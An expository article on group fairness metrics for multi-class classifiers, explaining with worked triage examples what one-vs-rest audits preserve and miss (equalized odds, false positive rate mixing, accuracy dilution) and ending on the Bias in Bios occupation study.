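# Group Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class Classification: What One-vs-Rest Comparisons Miss

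## What do group fairness metrics compare, and how does one-vs-rest apply them to many classes?

Group fairness metrics compare how a classifier treats different groups of people. A classifier is a program that gives each person one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or A to F for an essay. A group is everyone who shares a value of a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, or a combination of such values. To compute a metric, an auditor picks a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, calculates it for each group, and takes the absolute difference between two groups, called the gap. With more than two groups, auditors often report the largest gap between any pair.

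Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that a statistical gap between groups is not necessarily discrimination. Under EU law, though, it may establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the burden of proof then shifts to the respondent.

Most group fairness metrics assume two labels, yes and no. Many decisions have more. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives school grades and disease severity as examples. The usual workaround is one-vs-rest, which turns a question with many answers into a yes/no question for each class by merging cells of a larger table, described next.

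### The confusion matrix

For example, a hospital triage system might sort patients into three classes: emergency, urgent and routine. Group A has 300 patients, 100 of whom truly belong to each class. The classifier labels 70 patients in each class correctly. It labels the other 30 emergency patients "urgent", the other 30 urgent patients "routine", and the other 30 routine patients "emergency".

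| Group A: true class | Labelled emergency | Labelled urgent | Labelled routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Urgent | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Routine | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

This is a confusion matrix, with one row per true class and one column per predicted class. An auditor makes one for each group. Its entries are usually rates. The cell in row j and column k holds P(Ŷ = k | Y = j), the probability that a group member whose true class Y is j receives the predicted class Ŷ = k, so each row sums to 1. Since every true class here has 100 patients, the counts are also percentages. The diagonal cells hold the correct predictions, and each off-diagonal cell holds one kind of error.

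All the basic rates can be computed from this table. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is computed across a row. Of 100 true emergencies, the classifier finds 70, so recall for that class is 70%. Precision is computed down a column. Of the 100 patients the classifier labels "emergency", 70 are emergencies, so precision is also 70%. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that gets a given label, which for "emergency" is 100 of 300, or 33%. Accuracy is the share of all patients on the diagonal, 210 of 300, or 70%.

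The false positive rate for "emergency" is the share of non-emergency patients who are labeled "emergency". Here that is 30 of 200, or 15%. Calculating this rate already requires a yes/no question, because urgent and routine patients are combined into a single class, "not an emergency". The 15% is an average of 0% among urgent patients and 30% among routine ones.

Recall, precision and accuracy match in this example only because the classes are the same size and the errors rotate evenly among them. In other cases they can differ greatly. Grazioso and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises all 90 healthy patients in a sample but detects only one of the 10 who have a disease. Its precision for the disease is 100%, because its one positive prediction is correct, but its recall is 10% and its accuracy is 91%.

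### Three families of criteria

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce the dozens of proposed fairness criteria to essentially three in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Each is a statistical independence condition on the true class Y, the predicted class Ŷ and the group G. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and any variable after the bar (|) is held fixed.

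- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ G: the label a person receives does not depend on the group.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ G | Y: among people of the same true class, the label does not depend on the group.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ G | Ŷ: among people with the same label, the true class does not depend on the group.

For a classifier with two labels, 1 ("positive") and 0 ("negative"), each family yields familiar metrics.

| Binary metric | Family | What must be the same in every group |
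|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independence | Selection rate: P(Ŷ = 1) |
| Equal opportunity | Separation (in part) | Recall: P(Ŷ = 1) given Y = 1 |
| Equalized odds | Separation | Recall, and the false positive rate: P(Ŷ = 1) given Y = 0 |
| Predictive parity | Sufficiency (in part) | Precision: P(Y = 1) given Ŷ = 1 |

"Positive" means only the class that the auditor has singled out. In hiring it is the desirable outcome, so a false negative is a lost opportunity, while in triage it is "emergency", so a false negative is a missed emergency. Barocas and colleagues say that switching between these two conventions is a frequent source of confusion.

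Demographic parity is the simplest of the four, since it doesn't require knowing anyone's true class. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. And if the groups differ in class mix (the shares of their members who truly belong to each class), even a classifier that makes no mistakes fails it. They proposed equalized odds instead, which a perfect classifier always satisfies. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people in the "advantaged" class, such as borrowers who would repay.

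Predictive parity measures fairness from the perspective of the person reading the label. A nurse who sees "emergency" on a chart wants it to be equally reliable whatever group the patient belongs to. The binary metric checks this only for the positive label. Full sufficiency would also require the negative label to be equally reliable in every group.

The same predictions can look fair on one metric and unfair on another. The teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a simple statistical model on synthetic data about job applicants. The model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, a demographic parity gap of 0.12. Among applicants suitable for the job, it rejects 19% of men, 26% of women and 36% of non-binary people, an equal opportunity gap of 0.17. The 36% figure is rough because it is based on only 14 suitable applicants. Precision, however, is between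 77% and 82% in all three groups, so an employer who checked only the selected applicants would see little difference between the groups.

Often no adjustment can remove such a conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when the share of people who are actually positive differs between groups, an imperfect binary classifier with equal precision across groups must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. The triage example shows why. In Group A, "emergency" has a recall of 70%, a false positive rate of 15% and a precision of 70%. If the same recall and false positive rate apply to a second group with 20 emergencies and 200 other patients, the classifier finds 14 of the 20 emergencies and wrongly labels 30 other patients as emergencies. Its precision is then 14 in 44, or 32%, less than half its precision in Group A.

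The best-known dispute in the field arose from this conflict. It concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were classified as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true, because ProPublica's was about separation and the developer's was about sufficiency.

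Accuracy parity, which belongs to none of the three families, holds when the overall share of correct predictions is equal across groups.

### Why two classes are a special case

With two classes, each row of the confusion matrix has two cells that sum to 1. Fix one and the other follows:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = y, G = g) = 1 − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g).

If a two-class classifier finds 70% of the emergencies, it must label the other 30% as non-emergencies. The two-class matrix therefore has only two free numbers, one per row, and these are given by the recall and the false positive rate. This is why equalized odds needs only two equations to cover everything the classifier does to each true class.

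With K classes, each row has K − 1 free numbers, so the matrix has K(K − 1), which is six for three classes and ninety for ten. A recall of 70% for emergencies no longer determines how the classifier labels the other 30%. In Group A it labels them all "urgent", but recall would be the same if it labeled them all "routine" or split them between the two.

For a binary classifier, requiring groups to have equal rates of the label 1 in each true class is equivalent to requiring equal recall in each class or identical confusion matrices. These conditions are not equivalent when there are more than two classes. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, show this with two groups whose three-class confusion matrices have the same first column. In both groups, 40% of the people who truly belong to the second class get the first label.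 In one group, 20% are labelled correctly and 40% get the third label, while in the other, 50% are labelled correctly and 10% get the third label. An auditor who checked only the first column would find parity and miss this difference in recall.

The definitions of the three families apply to many classes without any change of wording. Barocas and colleagues note that separation applies when the variables take more than two values, and Hardt and colleagues had made the same remark about equalized odds in 2016. However, checking a family by looking at only one or two rates no longer works when there are many classes.

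### One-vs-rest, and two ways of doing it

One-vs-rest reduces a multi-class problem to a two-class one. The auditor treats one class as positive, merges all the others into a single negative class, and computes the binary metrics for each group. A full audit repeats this for every class, while a partial audit covers only the class that seems to matter most.

For "emergency or not", Group A's nine cells collapse into four:

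| Group A: true class | Labelled emergency | Labelled not emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not emergency | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The 170 in the lower right is the sum of four cells: 70 urgent patients labeled correctly, 70 routine patients labeled correctly, 30 urgent patients labeled "routine", and an empty cell for routine patients labeled "urgent". Recall, precision, the selection rate and the false positive rate for "emergency" are unchanged, but accuracy has risen from 70% to 80%. The 30 urgent patients labeled "routine" now count as correct because they are not emergencies and the classifier did not label them as emergencies. Collapsing the table to "urgent or not" or to "routine or not" gives the same four numbers.

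Merging can happen at two points, and Grazioso and colleagues name each one. In prediction binarization, developers train the classifier on all the classes, and the auditor merges them only when measuring fairness. The collapsed triage table is an example, since every patient keeps the label the real system gave and the auditor ignores the difference between two of the labels.

Target binarization merges the classes before training. The hospital would relabel each patient in its records as "emergency" or "not emergency", train a new classifier on those records, and audit that classifier. Its confusion matrix can't be calculated from the three-class table, because a classifier trained on a different task makes different mistakes. If the wards keep using the three-class system, the audit describes a classifier that isn't used on patients. Prediction binarization audits the system in use, but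 it still discards the distinctions between the classes merged into "the rest".

### Why audits took this route

Researchers historically worked almost exclusively on binary problems because, according to Grazioso and colleagues, two classes keep the probability distributions simple. Hardt and colleagues stated their definition for targets of any kind but focused mostly on the binary case, which they considered centrally important in many applications and sufficient to show the main conceptual and technical difficulties. This focus carried over into software. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely known Python library Fairlearn, describes the library's ready-made demographic parity functions as measures for binary classification data.

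The available datasets also pushed research toward yes/no problems. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted the datasets used in 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult, drawn from a US census survey, was used most, with 118 uses, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German Credit with 35. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022), which uses all three in its tests, notes that they normally serve as yes/no problems. Adult is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit whether a bank customer is a good or a bad credit risk. Multi-class data remain so scarce that in 2026 Grazioso and colleagues had to construct a three-class version of Adult by splitting the lower earners according to education.

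A binary benchmark can come from a system with more than two outputs. The original COMPAS tool gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10, as Alghamdi and colleagues point out. To count false positives, an analyst has to choose the score at which "high risk" begins and merge the scores into two classes. Chouldechova tried the whole range of cutoffs and found that predictive parity held approximately from a cutoff of 4 upwards, while the error rates stayed unbalanced throughout.

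## What does one-vs-rest keep, and what does it lose?

An auditor who builds only one table, such as "emergency or not", learns little about the other classes. A thorough auditor builds a table for each of the K classes in each group, using the labels the classifier actually assigned. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) describes this as a standard approach, in which the auditor computes a rate for each class and group and then aggregates the differences.

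A full set of one-vs-rest tables gives each group's exact recall, selection rate and precision for every class. It doesn't show which wrong class the misclassified cases are assigned to, so it can miss a serious bias. Its false positive rates can also differ between two groups even when the classifier mistakes each class for each other class at the same rate in both.

### What one table contains

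Let p_j be the share of a group's members whose true class is j, and let a_jk be the rate at which the classifier gives those members label k. The p's are the group's class mix, and the a's are the cells of its confusion matrix, with the recalls a_kk on the diagonal. The product p_j a_jk is the share of the whole group that belongs to class j and receives label k.

The one-vs-rest table for class k then has four cells, here as shares of the group:

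| | Labeled k | Not labeled k |
|---|---|---|
| Truly k | p_k a_kk | p_k (1 − a_kk) |
| Truly another class | sum of p_j a_jk over all j other than k | everyone else |

Three rates follow directly:

- Recall is the top-left cell divided by its row total, which gives a_kk.
- The selection rate, q_k, is the sum of the left column, or p_j a_jk added up over every class j.
- Precision is the top-left cell divided by the left column, or p_k a_kk / q_k.

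All three rates are the same as those an auditor would get from the full K-class matrix, because none of them depends on telling the other classes apart. To calculate recall for emergencies, for example, the auditor only needs to know whether each emergency patient was labeled "emergency" or something else.

The false positive rate, f_k, is different:

f_k = (sum of p_j a_jk over all j other than k) / (1 − p_k).

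This is an average of the rates at which each of the other classes receives label k, weighted by each class's share of the merged "rest". Putzel and Lee (2022) derive the same expression, which they call the "false detection rate", in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*. Their paper takes Hardt and colleagues' method for adjusting a trained classifier's predictions and extends it to more than two classes.

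The class mix, the recall and the selection rate determine both the false positive rate, whose numerator is q_k − p_k a_kk, and the precision. Each table therefore holds only three independent facts about a group: how common the class is, how often the classifier recognizes it, and how often the classifier assigns its label.

### The criteria that survive

Multi-class demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups for every label, and the K one-vs-rest tables contain those rates. The largest selection-rate gap across the tables is therefore the multi-class demographic parity gap. The tables also give the gaps for class-wise recall parity, which compares recalls, and multi-class predictive parity, which compares precisions.

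*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes three common fairness criteria as sums over the cells of each group's confusion matrix. Demographic parity uses only the column totals and equal opportunity only the diagonal, and one-vs-rest tables contain both. Equalized odds uses every cell separately, but one-vs-rest tables combine some of those cells.

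| Multi-class criterion | What it compares | Do the K tables determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate for each label | Yes |
| Class-wise recall parity | Recall in each class | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Precision for each label | Yes |
| Accuracy parity | Sum of p_k a_kk over all classes | Yes, by adding the "truly k, labeled k" cells of all K tables |
| Equalized odds | Every cell a_jk | No, with three or more classes |
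| Full sufficiency | The true classes of the people who receive each label | No, with three or more classes |

The accuracy calculated within a single one-vs-rest table is another matter, since it counts many wrong labels as correct.

Results from Grazioso and colleagues illustrate the demographic parity identity. On their three-class version of the Adult census data, the selection-rate gaps between men and women were 0.049 for low income with low education, 0.323 for low income with high education, and 0.274 for high income. The gap measured on all three classes at once was also 0.323. An auditor who compared only the first class with the other two would have reported a gap less than a sixth as large.

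In another of their results, the two measures differ only because they are averaged over ten splits of the data. They are equal within any one split, so the result is not a counterexample. On data about university students, with groups defined by gender and international status, the largest one-vs-rest gap averaged 0.414 and the multi-class gap averaged 0.484. If different classes have the largest gap in different splits, the average of the largest gaps exceeds the largest of the average gaps.

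### How many rates are missing

A group's confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free rates. The K tables fix K of them through the recalls. Given the class mix, they fix another K − 1 through the selection rates, because the last selection rate follows from the others. That makes 2K − 1 in total, which leaves

K(K − 1) − (2K − 1) = K² − 3K + 1

rates undetermined when K is at least 3.

| Classes | Free rates in the matrix | Fixed by all K tables | Undetermined |
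|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 90 | 19 | 71 |
| 28 | 756 | 55 | 701 |

The formula doesn't apply to two classes, because the two recalls already determine the whole matrix, so the selection rates add no information. Almost four fifths of the matrix is undetermined with ten classes, and 93% is undetermined with 28.

This is because the tables record how many errors leave each true class and how many arrive at each label, but don't link the two. Similarly, an airline might know how many passengers left each airport and how many landed at each one, but not which routes they flew. With two airports, the totals determine the routes, since everyone who leaves one lands at the other. With three, each departing passenger has two possible destinations. The number of routes grows roughly with the square of the number of airports, while the number of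 totals grows only in proportion to it.

Statisticians used this count long before fairness audits, for tables whose rows and columns have the same categories. Anderson's (2015) lecture notes, *Models for Matched Pairs*, cover a model that exactly reproduces such a table's row totals, column totals and diagonal. For a table with I categories, the number of ways left for the data to depart from the model is (I − 1)(I − 1) − I, the same formula as above. This number is 5 for a table of migration between four American regions and 1 for a table of ratings by the film critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert, who each rated 160 films as "con", "mixed" or "pro".

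In the film table, the single missing number could be how many films Siskel rated "con" and Ebert rated "mixed". Each critic's totals and the number of agreements in each category show only that this number is between 0 and 16. It was 8, and adding it to those totals and agreements is enough to work out the remaining cells.

It is also possible to describe exactly which changes to a classifier's errors the tables can't detect. Hara, Takemura and Yoshida (2008), in *A Markov Basis for Conditional Test of Common Diagonal Effect*, cite a result by Aoki and Takemura about tables that share the same row totals, column totals and diagonal. Any such table can be turned into any other by repeating two kinds of change:

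- **A three-class cycle.** Errors that ran from class 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1 now run the other way round. This needs at least three classes.
- **A four-class swap.** Two people from different true classes exchange wrong labels. For example, a classifier of occupations used to label one nurse "teacher" and one surgeon "lawyer", and now labels the nurse "lawyer" and the surgeon "teacher". This needs at least four classes.

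Longer loops of errors are possible, but these short loops are enough to generate every case when the diagonal is fixed. *Exact tests to compare contingency tables under quasi-independence and quasi-symmetry* (2017) includes the same result.

### A bias that no table shows

The three-class cycle is enough to hide a dangerous difference in the triage example. In Group A, the classifier labels missed emergencies "urgent", missed urgent patients "routine" and missed routine patients "emergency". Group B has the same class mix and the same recalls, but its errors run the other way:

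| Group B: true class | Labeled emergency | Labeled urgent | Labeled routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Urgent | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Routine | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

For "emergency or not", each group has 70 emergencies labeled correctly, 30 missed and 30 false positives among 200 other patients. The groups' tables for "urgent or not" and "routine or not" also match. In both groups and for every class, recall is 0.70, the false positive rate is 0.15, precision is 0.70 and the selection rate is one third. An auditor who compared every one-vs-rest rate would find no gap between the groups, even though the classifier sends 30% of Group B's emergencies to routine care and none of Group A's.

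Grazioso and colleagues also use triage to explain that equal recall doesn't determine where the missed patients end up. In the present example, adding the selection rates, precisions and false positive rates doesn't determine this either.

Groups A and B are the two ends of a range. Let x be the number of emergency patients labeled "urgent", so 30 − x are labeled "routine". Group A has x = 30 and Group B has x = 0. Once x is chosen, the totals fix every other cell. For example, the classifier must label x routine patients and 30 − x urgent patients "emergency". Any x from 0 to 30 produces the same three tables.

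The difference also matters to a nurse who reads the labels. Of the 100 patients labeled "routine" in each group, 70 are routine, so precision is equal. The other 30 are urgent patients in Group A and emergencies in Group B. The classifier therefore satisfies multi-class predictive parity but not full sufficiency.

One-vs-rest tables can hide less when the classifier makes fewer errors. If recall for emergencies is 99% in both groups, the rate of any particular error on emergency patients can differ between the groups by at most one percentage point. The column totals can narrow the range further. If the classifier wrongly labeled only five patients "routine", at most five of them were emergencies, even if it missed 30 emergencies in total. For an accurate classifier, the number of undetermined rates therefore overstates how much the tables leave unknown.

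### When the false positive rate misleads

The false positive rates failed to show a real difference between Groups A and B. They can also differ between two groups when the classifier makes every kind of error at the same rate in both. Suppose Groups C and D have 500 patients each and differ only in class mix. The classifier has the same confusion matrix for both groups. It labels 40% of urgent patients "emergency" (a_21 = 0.4) and never labels routine patients "emergency" (a_31 = 0).

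| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| True emergencies | 100 | 100 |
| True urgent patients | 300 | 100 |
| True routine patients | 100 | 300 |
| Urgent patients labeled "emergency" | 120 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Routine patients labeled "emergency" | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| False positive rate for "emergency" | 120 of 400 = 0.30 | 40 of 400 = 0.10 |

The classifier satisfies multi-class equalized odds perfectly, but a one-vs-rest audit would report a gap of 0.20. The whole gap arises because urgent patients make up three quarters of the merged "rest" in Group C but one quarter in Group D.

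This can't happen in a problem with only two classes, because the false positive rate is then a single cell of the confusion matrix and doesn't depend on the class mix. The auditor also wouldn't notice the problem by checking how common emergencies are, since they make up 20% of both groups.

The 0.20 gap reflects a real difference between the groups. A non-emergency patient in Group C is three times as likely to be labeled an emergency as one in Group D, because more of Group C's non-emergency patients are urgent. But equalized odds is supposed to compare people of the same true class, and among urgent patients the two groups have equal rates. Demographic parity, which ignores the true class, is the criterion that should register a difference in class mix.

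The weights can also hide a gap. If the classifier instead labeled 10% of urgent patients "emergency" in Group C and 30% in Group D, with the same patients as before, it would mislabel 30 of 300 urgent patients in Group C and 30 of 100 in Group D. Both groups have 400 non-emergency patients, so both false positive rates would be 30 of 400, or 0.075. The rates would match even though urgent patients in Group D are three times as likely to be labeled "emergency", because Group C has three times as many urgent patients.

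The tables for the other classes might reveal the problem, but they don't have to. With the following rates, every recall and every false positive rate is equal across the two groups:

| True class | C: emergency | C: urgent | C: routine | D: emergency | D: urgent | D: routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 55% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Urgent | 10% | 70% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
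| Routine | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

In each group, the false positive rate is 0.075 for "emergency" and 0.225 for both "urgent" and "routine". The selection rates for "urgent" and "routine" differ between the groups by 19 percentage points, but an auditor would expect that from groups with such different class mixes. The tables don't show that the classifier sends 45% of Group D's emergencies to routine care, compared with 30% of Group C's.

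These groups satisfy what Putzel and Lee call "classwise" equality of odds, which requires equal recalls and equal false positive rates for every class. They note that it lets a classifier "trade" a lower rate of one kind of error for a higher rate of another within the same group. They introduce it as a less strict alternative to "term-by-term" equality, which requires every cell of the matrix to match. When class mixes differ, however, groups can satisfy term-by-term equality and still fail the classwise version, as in the first C and D example. A developer who enforced the classwise version there would have to change a classifier that already makes every kind of error equally often in both groups, and could end up with unequal matrices like those in the last table.

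The mixed rate also appears in research on methods designed for many classes. Alghamdi and colleagues evaluate FairProjection, their method for adjusting a trained classifier's outputs, with a score called mean equalized odds. For each class and pair of groups, they average the gap in recall and the gap in the one-vs-rest false positive rate, then take the largest of these averages as the score. Groups A and B would get a perfect 0, despite the difference in what happens to missed emergencies. Groups C and D would also score 0 with the unequal matrices in the last table, but at least 0.10 with identical matrices and the false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.10.

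### Which faults can more tables fix?

Critics of one-vs-rest often have several problems in mind at once. Grazioso and colleagues, for instance, describe a "blind spot" that arises because the method merges different classes into one baseline. Three faults are worth separating because they have different remedies.

One-vs-rest loses information when an audit covers only one chosen class. A hospital that builds only the "emergency" table can't see whether the classifier recognizes "urgent" patients equally well in every group. Building a table for each of the other classes recovers all the missing selection rates, recalls and precisions.

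A one-vs-rest table also ignores errors between the classes merged into "rest". In the "emergency" table, an urgent patient labeled "routine" counts as a correct negative. Building all K tables reveals the error only in part, as a missed case in the "urgent" table and a false positive in the "routine" table. The auditor can't tell that the two entries are the same patient, and the undetermined rates measure that missing connection.

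Merging labels in this way can hide a disparity but can't create one. If each kind of error on urgent patients is equally common in two groups, any combination of those errors is equally common too. Sabato and colleagues prove a stronger result for their own measure of unfairness, the smallest share of the population that the classifier must be treating differently from some common baseline. Treating several predicted labels as equivalent for people of the same true class never increases this measure.

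The last fault is that the false positive rate mixes true classes, which can create a false disparity or hide a real one. Adding more tables doesn't help, since the false positive rate in each one also mixes true classes. An auditor can fix this by reporting the rate separately for each true class, with one rate for urgent patients labeled "emergency" and another for routine patients. An auditor could instead weight the true classes the same way in every group, which would remove the false alarm in Groups C and D. But other differences could still cancel out, and calculating the reweighted rate requires the individual cells of the matrix anyway.

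An auditor with a record of each person's true and predicted class already has those cells, because the one-vs-rest tables are made from them, but an outsider who sees only published rates for each class does not. Sabato and colleagues offer a partial test for a harder case, in which the outsider knows only each group's class mix and selection rates. The test searches for a single confusion matrix that would produce the observed selection rates in every group. If none exists, the classifier can't satisfy multi-class equalized odds. Published recalls would make the test stricter by fixing the matrix's diagonal.

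If the search does find a common matrix, the groups' actual matrices may still differ. For example, one matrix reproduces every one-vs-rest table for both Group C and Group D, even though the two groups are treated unequally. It keeps the recalls of 55%, 70% and 70%, labels 7.5% of both urgent and routine patients "emergency", and sets each of the other error rates to 22.5%. From the tables alone, an outsider couldn't tell a classifier with this matrix in both groups from the one that sends 45% of Group D's emergencies to routine care.

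## What does overall accuracy hide that recall in each class reveals?

An outsider may have even less to go on than a set of one-vs-rest tables. Often there is only one accuracy figure per group. That figure is a weighted average of the group's recalls, with its class mix as the weights:

accuracy = p_1 a_11 + p_2 a_22 + … + p_K a_KK.

A group's overall accuracy depends on its recall in each class and the share of its members in each class, and both can differ between groups. Two groups can therefore have the same accuracy even though the classifier recognizes some classes much better in one group than in the other. They can also have different accuracies when the recall for each class is the same in both groups, because their class shares differ. Comparing recall one class at a time distinguishes these cases.

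### Offsetting and composition

Four more groups of triage patients show both problems:

| Group | Recall: emergency, urgent, routine | Class mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90%, 70%, 50% | one third each | 70% |
| F | 50%, 70%, 90% | one third each | 70% |
| G | 90%, 70%, 50% | 60%, 20%, 20% | 78% |
| H | 90%, 70%, 50% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 62% |

Groups E and F have the same overall accuracy because the differences in recall between them offset each other. The classifier misses 10% of emergencies in Group E and 50% in Group F, but it misclassifies Group E's routine patients as often as it misses Group F's emergencies.

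Groups G and H have the same recall in every class, but their accuracy differs by 16 points because they have different mixes of classes. The classifier recognizes emergencies best, and Group G has three times as many of them as Group H.

Differences in class mix can even give the higher accuracy to the group with lower recall in every class. If every recall in Group G fell by five points, the classifier would recognize every class less well in Group G than in Group H, but Group G's accuracy would be 73%, still 11 points above Group H's. An auditor who knows the recalls and the class mixes can split such a gap into two parts. Here, the difference in recalls, weighted by the average of the two class mixes, contributes −5 points, and the difference in class mix, weighted by the average recalls, contributes +16 points.

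Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, with every class counting equally. Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification*, note that practitioners often prefer it to accuracy when some classes are much larger than others. It removes the composition effect, so Groups G and H both score 70%. But Groups E and F also both score 70%, which hides the 40-point gap in their emergency recall.

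Offsetting can happen with only two classes. Grazioso and colleagues give a toy example with two men and two women, where one person of each sex could repay a loan. A classifier that approves both men and rejects both women is right half the time for each sex. But its recall for people who could repay is 100% for men and 0% for women.

*Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in image recognition. A model may identify objects equally well overall in pictures of men and pictures of women, yet recognize neckties poorly when no man is present and handbags just as poorly when no woman is present.

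### One-vs-rest accuracy shrinks the gaps further

Computing accuracy from one-vs-rest tables adds another distortion, because each wrong label counts as a miss in one table, a false positive in another, and a correct result in the rest.

Every error therefore counts in exactly two of the K tables. If a group's true error rate is e, its K one-vs-rest error rates add up to 2e, and their average is 2e/K. In Group A of the triage example, the true error rate was 30%, and each of the three tables had an error rate of 20%, two thirds of the true rate.

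The dilution gets worse as classes are added. With ten classes, a group with 80% accuracy has an average one-vs-rest accuracy of 96%, and a group with 60% accuracy has an average of 92%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 4 points. With 28 classes, it would shrink to 1.4 points. An auditor who has all the one-vs-rest tables can recover the original gap by multiplying the average gap by K/2, where K is the number of classes.

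The rule can't be used to correct a single table, because it holds only for the average across tables, and only if gaps in opposite directions cancel. A single table can also show a larger gap than the true one. On the three-class version of the Adult census data that Grazioso and colleagues built, accuracy over all three classes differed between men and women by 3.7 points. The one-vs-rest accuracy gaps were 1.6 points for low income with low education, 3.8 for low income with high education, and 12.5 for high income. These are absolute values, but they fit the rule if the first two gaps favor one sex and the third favors the other, since 12.5 − 3.8 − 1.6 = 7.1, which is close to twice the true gap. An exact match isn't expected, because the figures are averages of absolute gaps over ten splits of the data. An auditor who looked only at "high income or not" would have reported an accuracy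 gap more than three times the true one.

One-vs-rest accuracy is especially insensitive to what happens in a rare class. Hall and colleagues write it, for a single table, as

accuracy = p_k × recall + (1 − p_k) × (1 − false positive rate).

If a class makes up 1% of each group, recall has a weight of only 1% in the accuracy for that class. If recall were 90% in one group and 50% in another, with equal false positive rates, the groups' accuracies would differ by only 0.4 points. Hall and colleagues consider accuracy less suitable than recall and false positive rates for comparing groups label by label, partly for this reason and partly because accuracy depends on how common the label is in each group. Recall has neither weakness. The false positive rate is less reliable in a multi-class problem because, as Groups C and D showed, it still depends on the mix of the other classes.

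### Class-wise recall parity and its many names

Class-wise recall parity requires recall to be equal across groups in every class:

P(Ŷ = k | Y = k, G = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = k, G = b) for every class k and every pair of groups a and b.

Requiring equal recall in each class means that the groups' confusion matrices must have the same diagonal. Requiring equal miss rates in each class is the same condition, since the miss rate is one minus the recall.

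Researchers use several names for class-wise recall parity, and some of those names also refer to other measures. This is partly because it can be seen as an extension of either binary equal opportunity, which compares recall in one class only, or binary equalized odds, which compares recall in both. With three or more classes, class-wise recall parity is weaker than multi-class equalized odds, which also compares every kind of error.

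Putzel and Lee call equal recall across groups in each class "multiclass equality of opportunity". Rouzot and colleagues list it as "equal opportunity (or overall accuracy)", although it isn't a condition on overall accuracy. They list the matching condition on miss rates as "overall misclassification rate", but their table of binary metrics uses that name for a group's total error rate. They also propose a narrower version that applies only to "sensitive labels", the outcomes with a great impact on people's lives.

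Grazioso and colleagues propose "diagonal equality" to end the ambiguity. *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) presents this formula as the multi-class extension of equalized odds. Grazioso and colleagues object that this is wrong because the formula ignores the off-diagonal cells. Some of the disagreement may come from the abbreviation "EO", which Purificato uses for equal opportunity in his doctoral thesis, *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling* (2025), and Grazioso and colleagues use for equalized odds.

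*Multi-Class Classification*, part of the documentation for Holistic AI's fairness library, adds another clash in terminology by using "Multiclass Equality of Opportunity" for the distance between the groups' whole confusion matrices. Readers have to check the formula, because two audits can report results under nearly the same name when one has compared only the diagonal and the other has compared every cell.

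### Bias in Bios

The classic study of recall gaps in each class is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography described a person in one of 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The researchers removed the first sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiting software might do something similar when it searches the web for candidates.

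The biographies are in the third person, so the researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. This gave them only two genders, a simplification they acknowledge. They calculated recall for women and for men in each occupation on a test set of about 99,000 biographies, and subtracted the men's recall from the women's.

They tried three ways of representing the text. The simplest, a bag of words, records only which words occur. The second averages word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode how words are used. The third is a neural network that processes the words in sequence. In all three, the recall gap followed the existing gender balance of the occupation. Women had the advantage in occupations where most people were women, and men in occupations where most were men. The correlations between the gap and the share of women in the occupation were high, and they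 stayed high when the researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs":

| Text representation | Correlation with gender words | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

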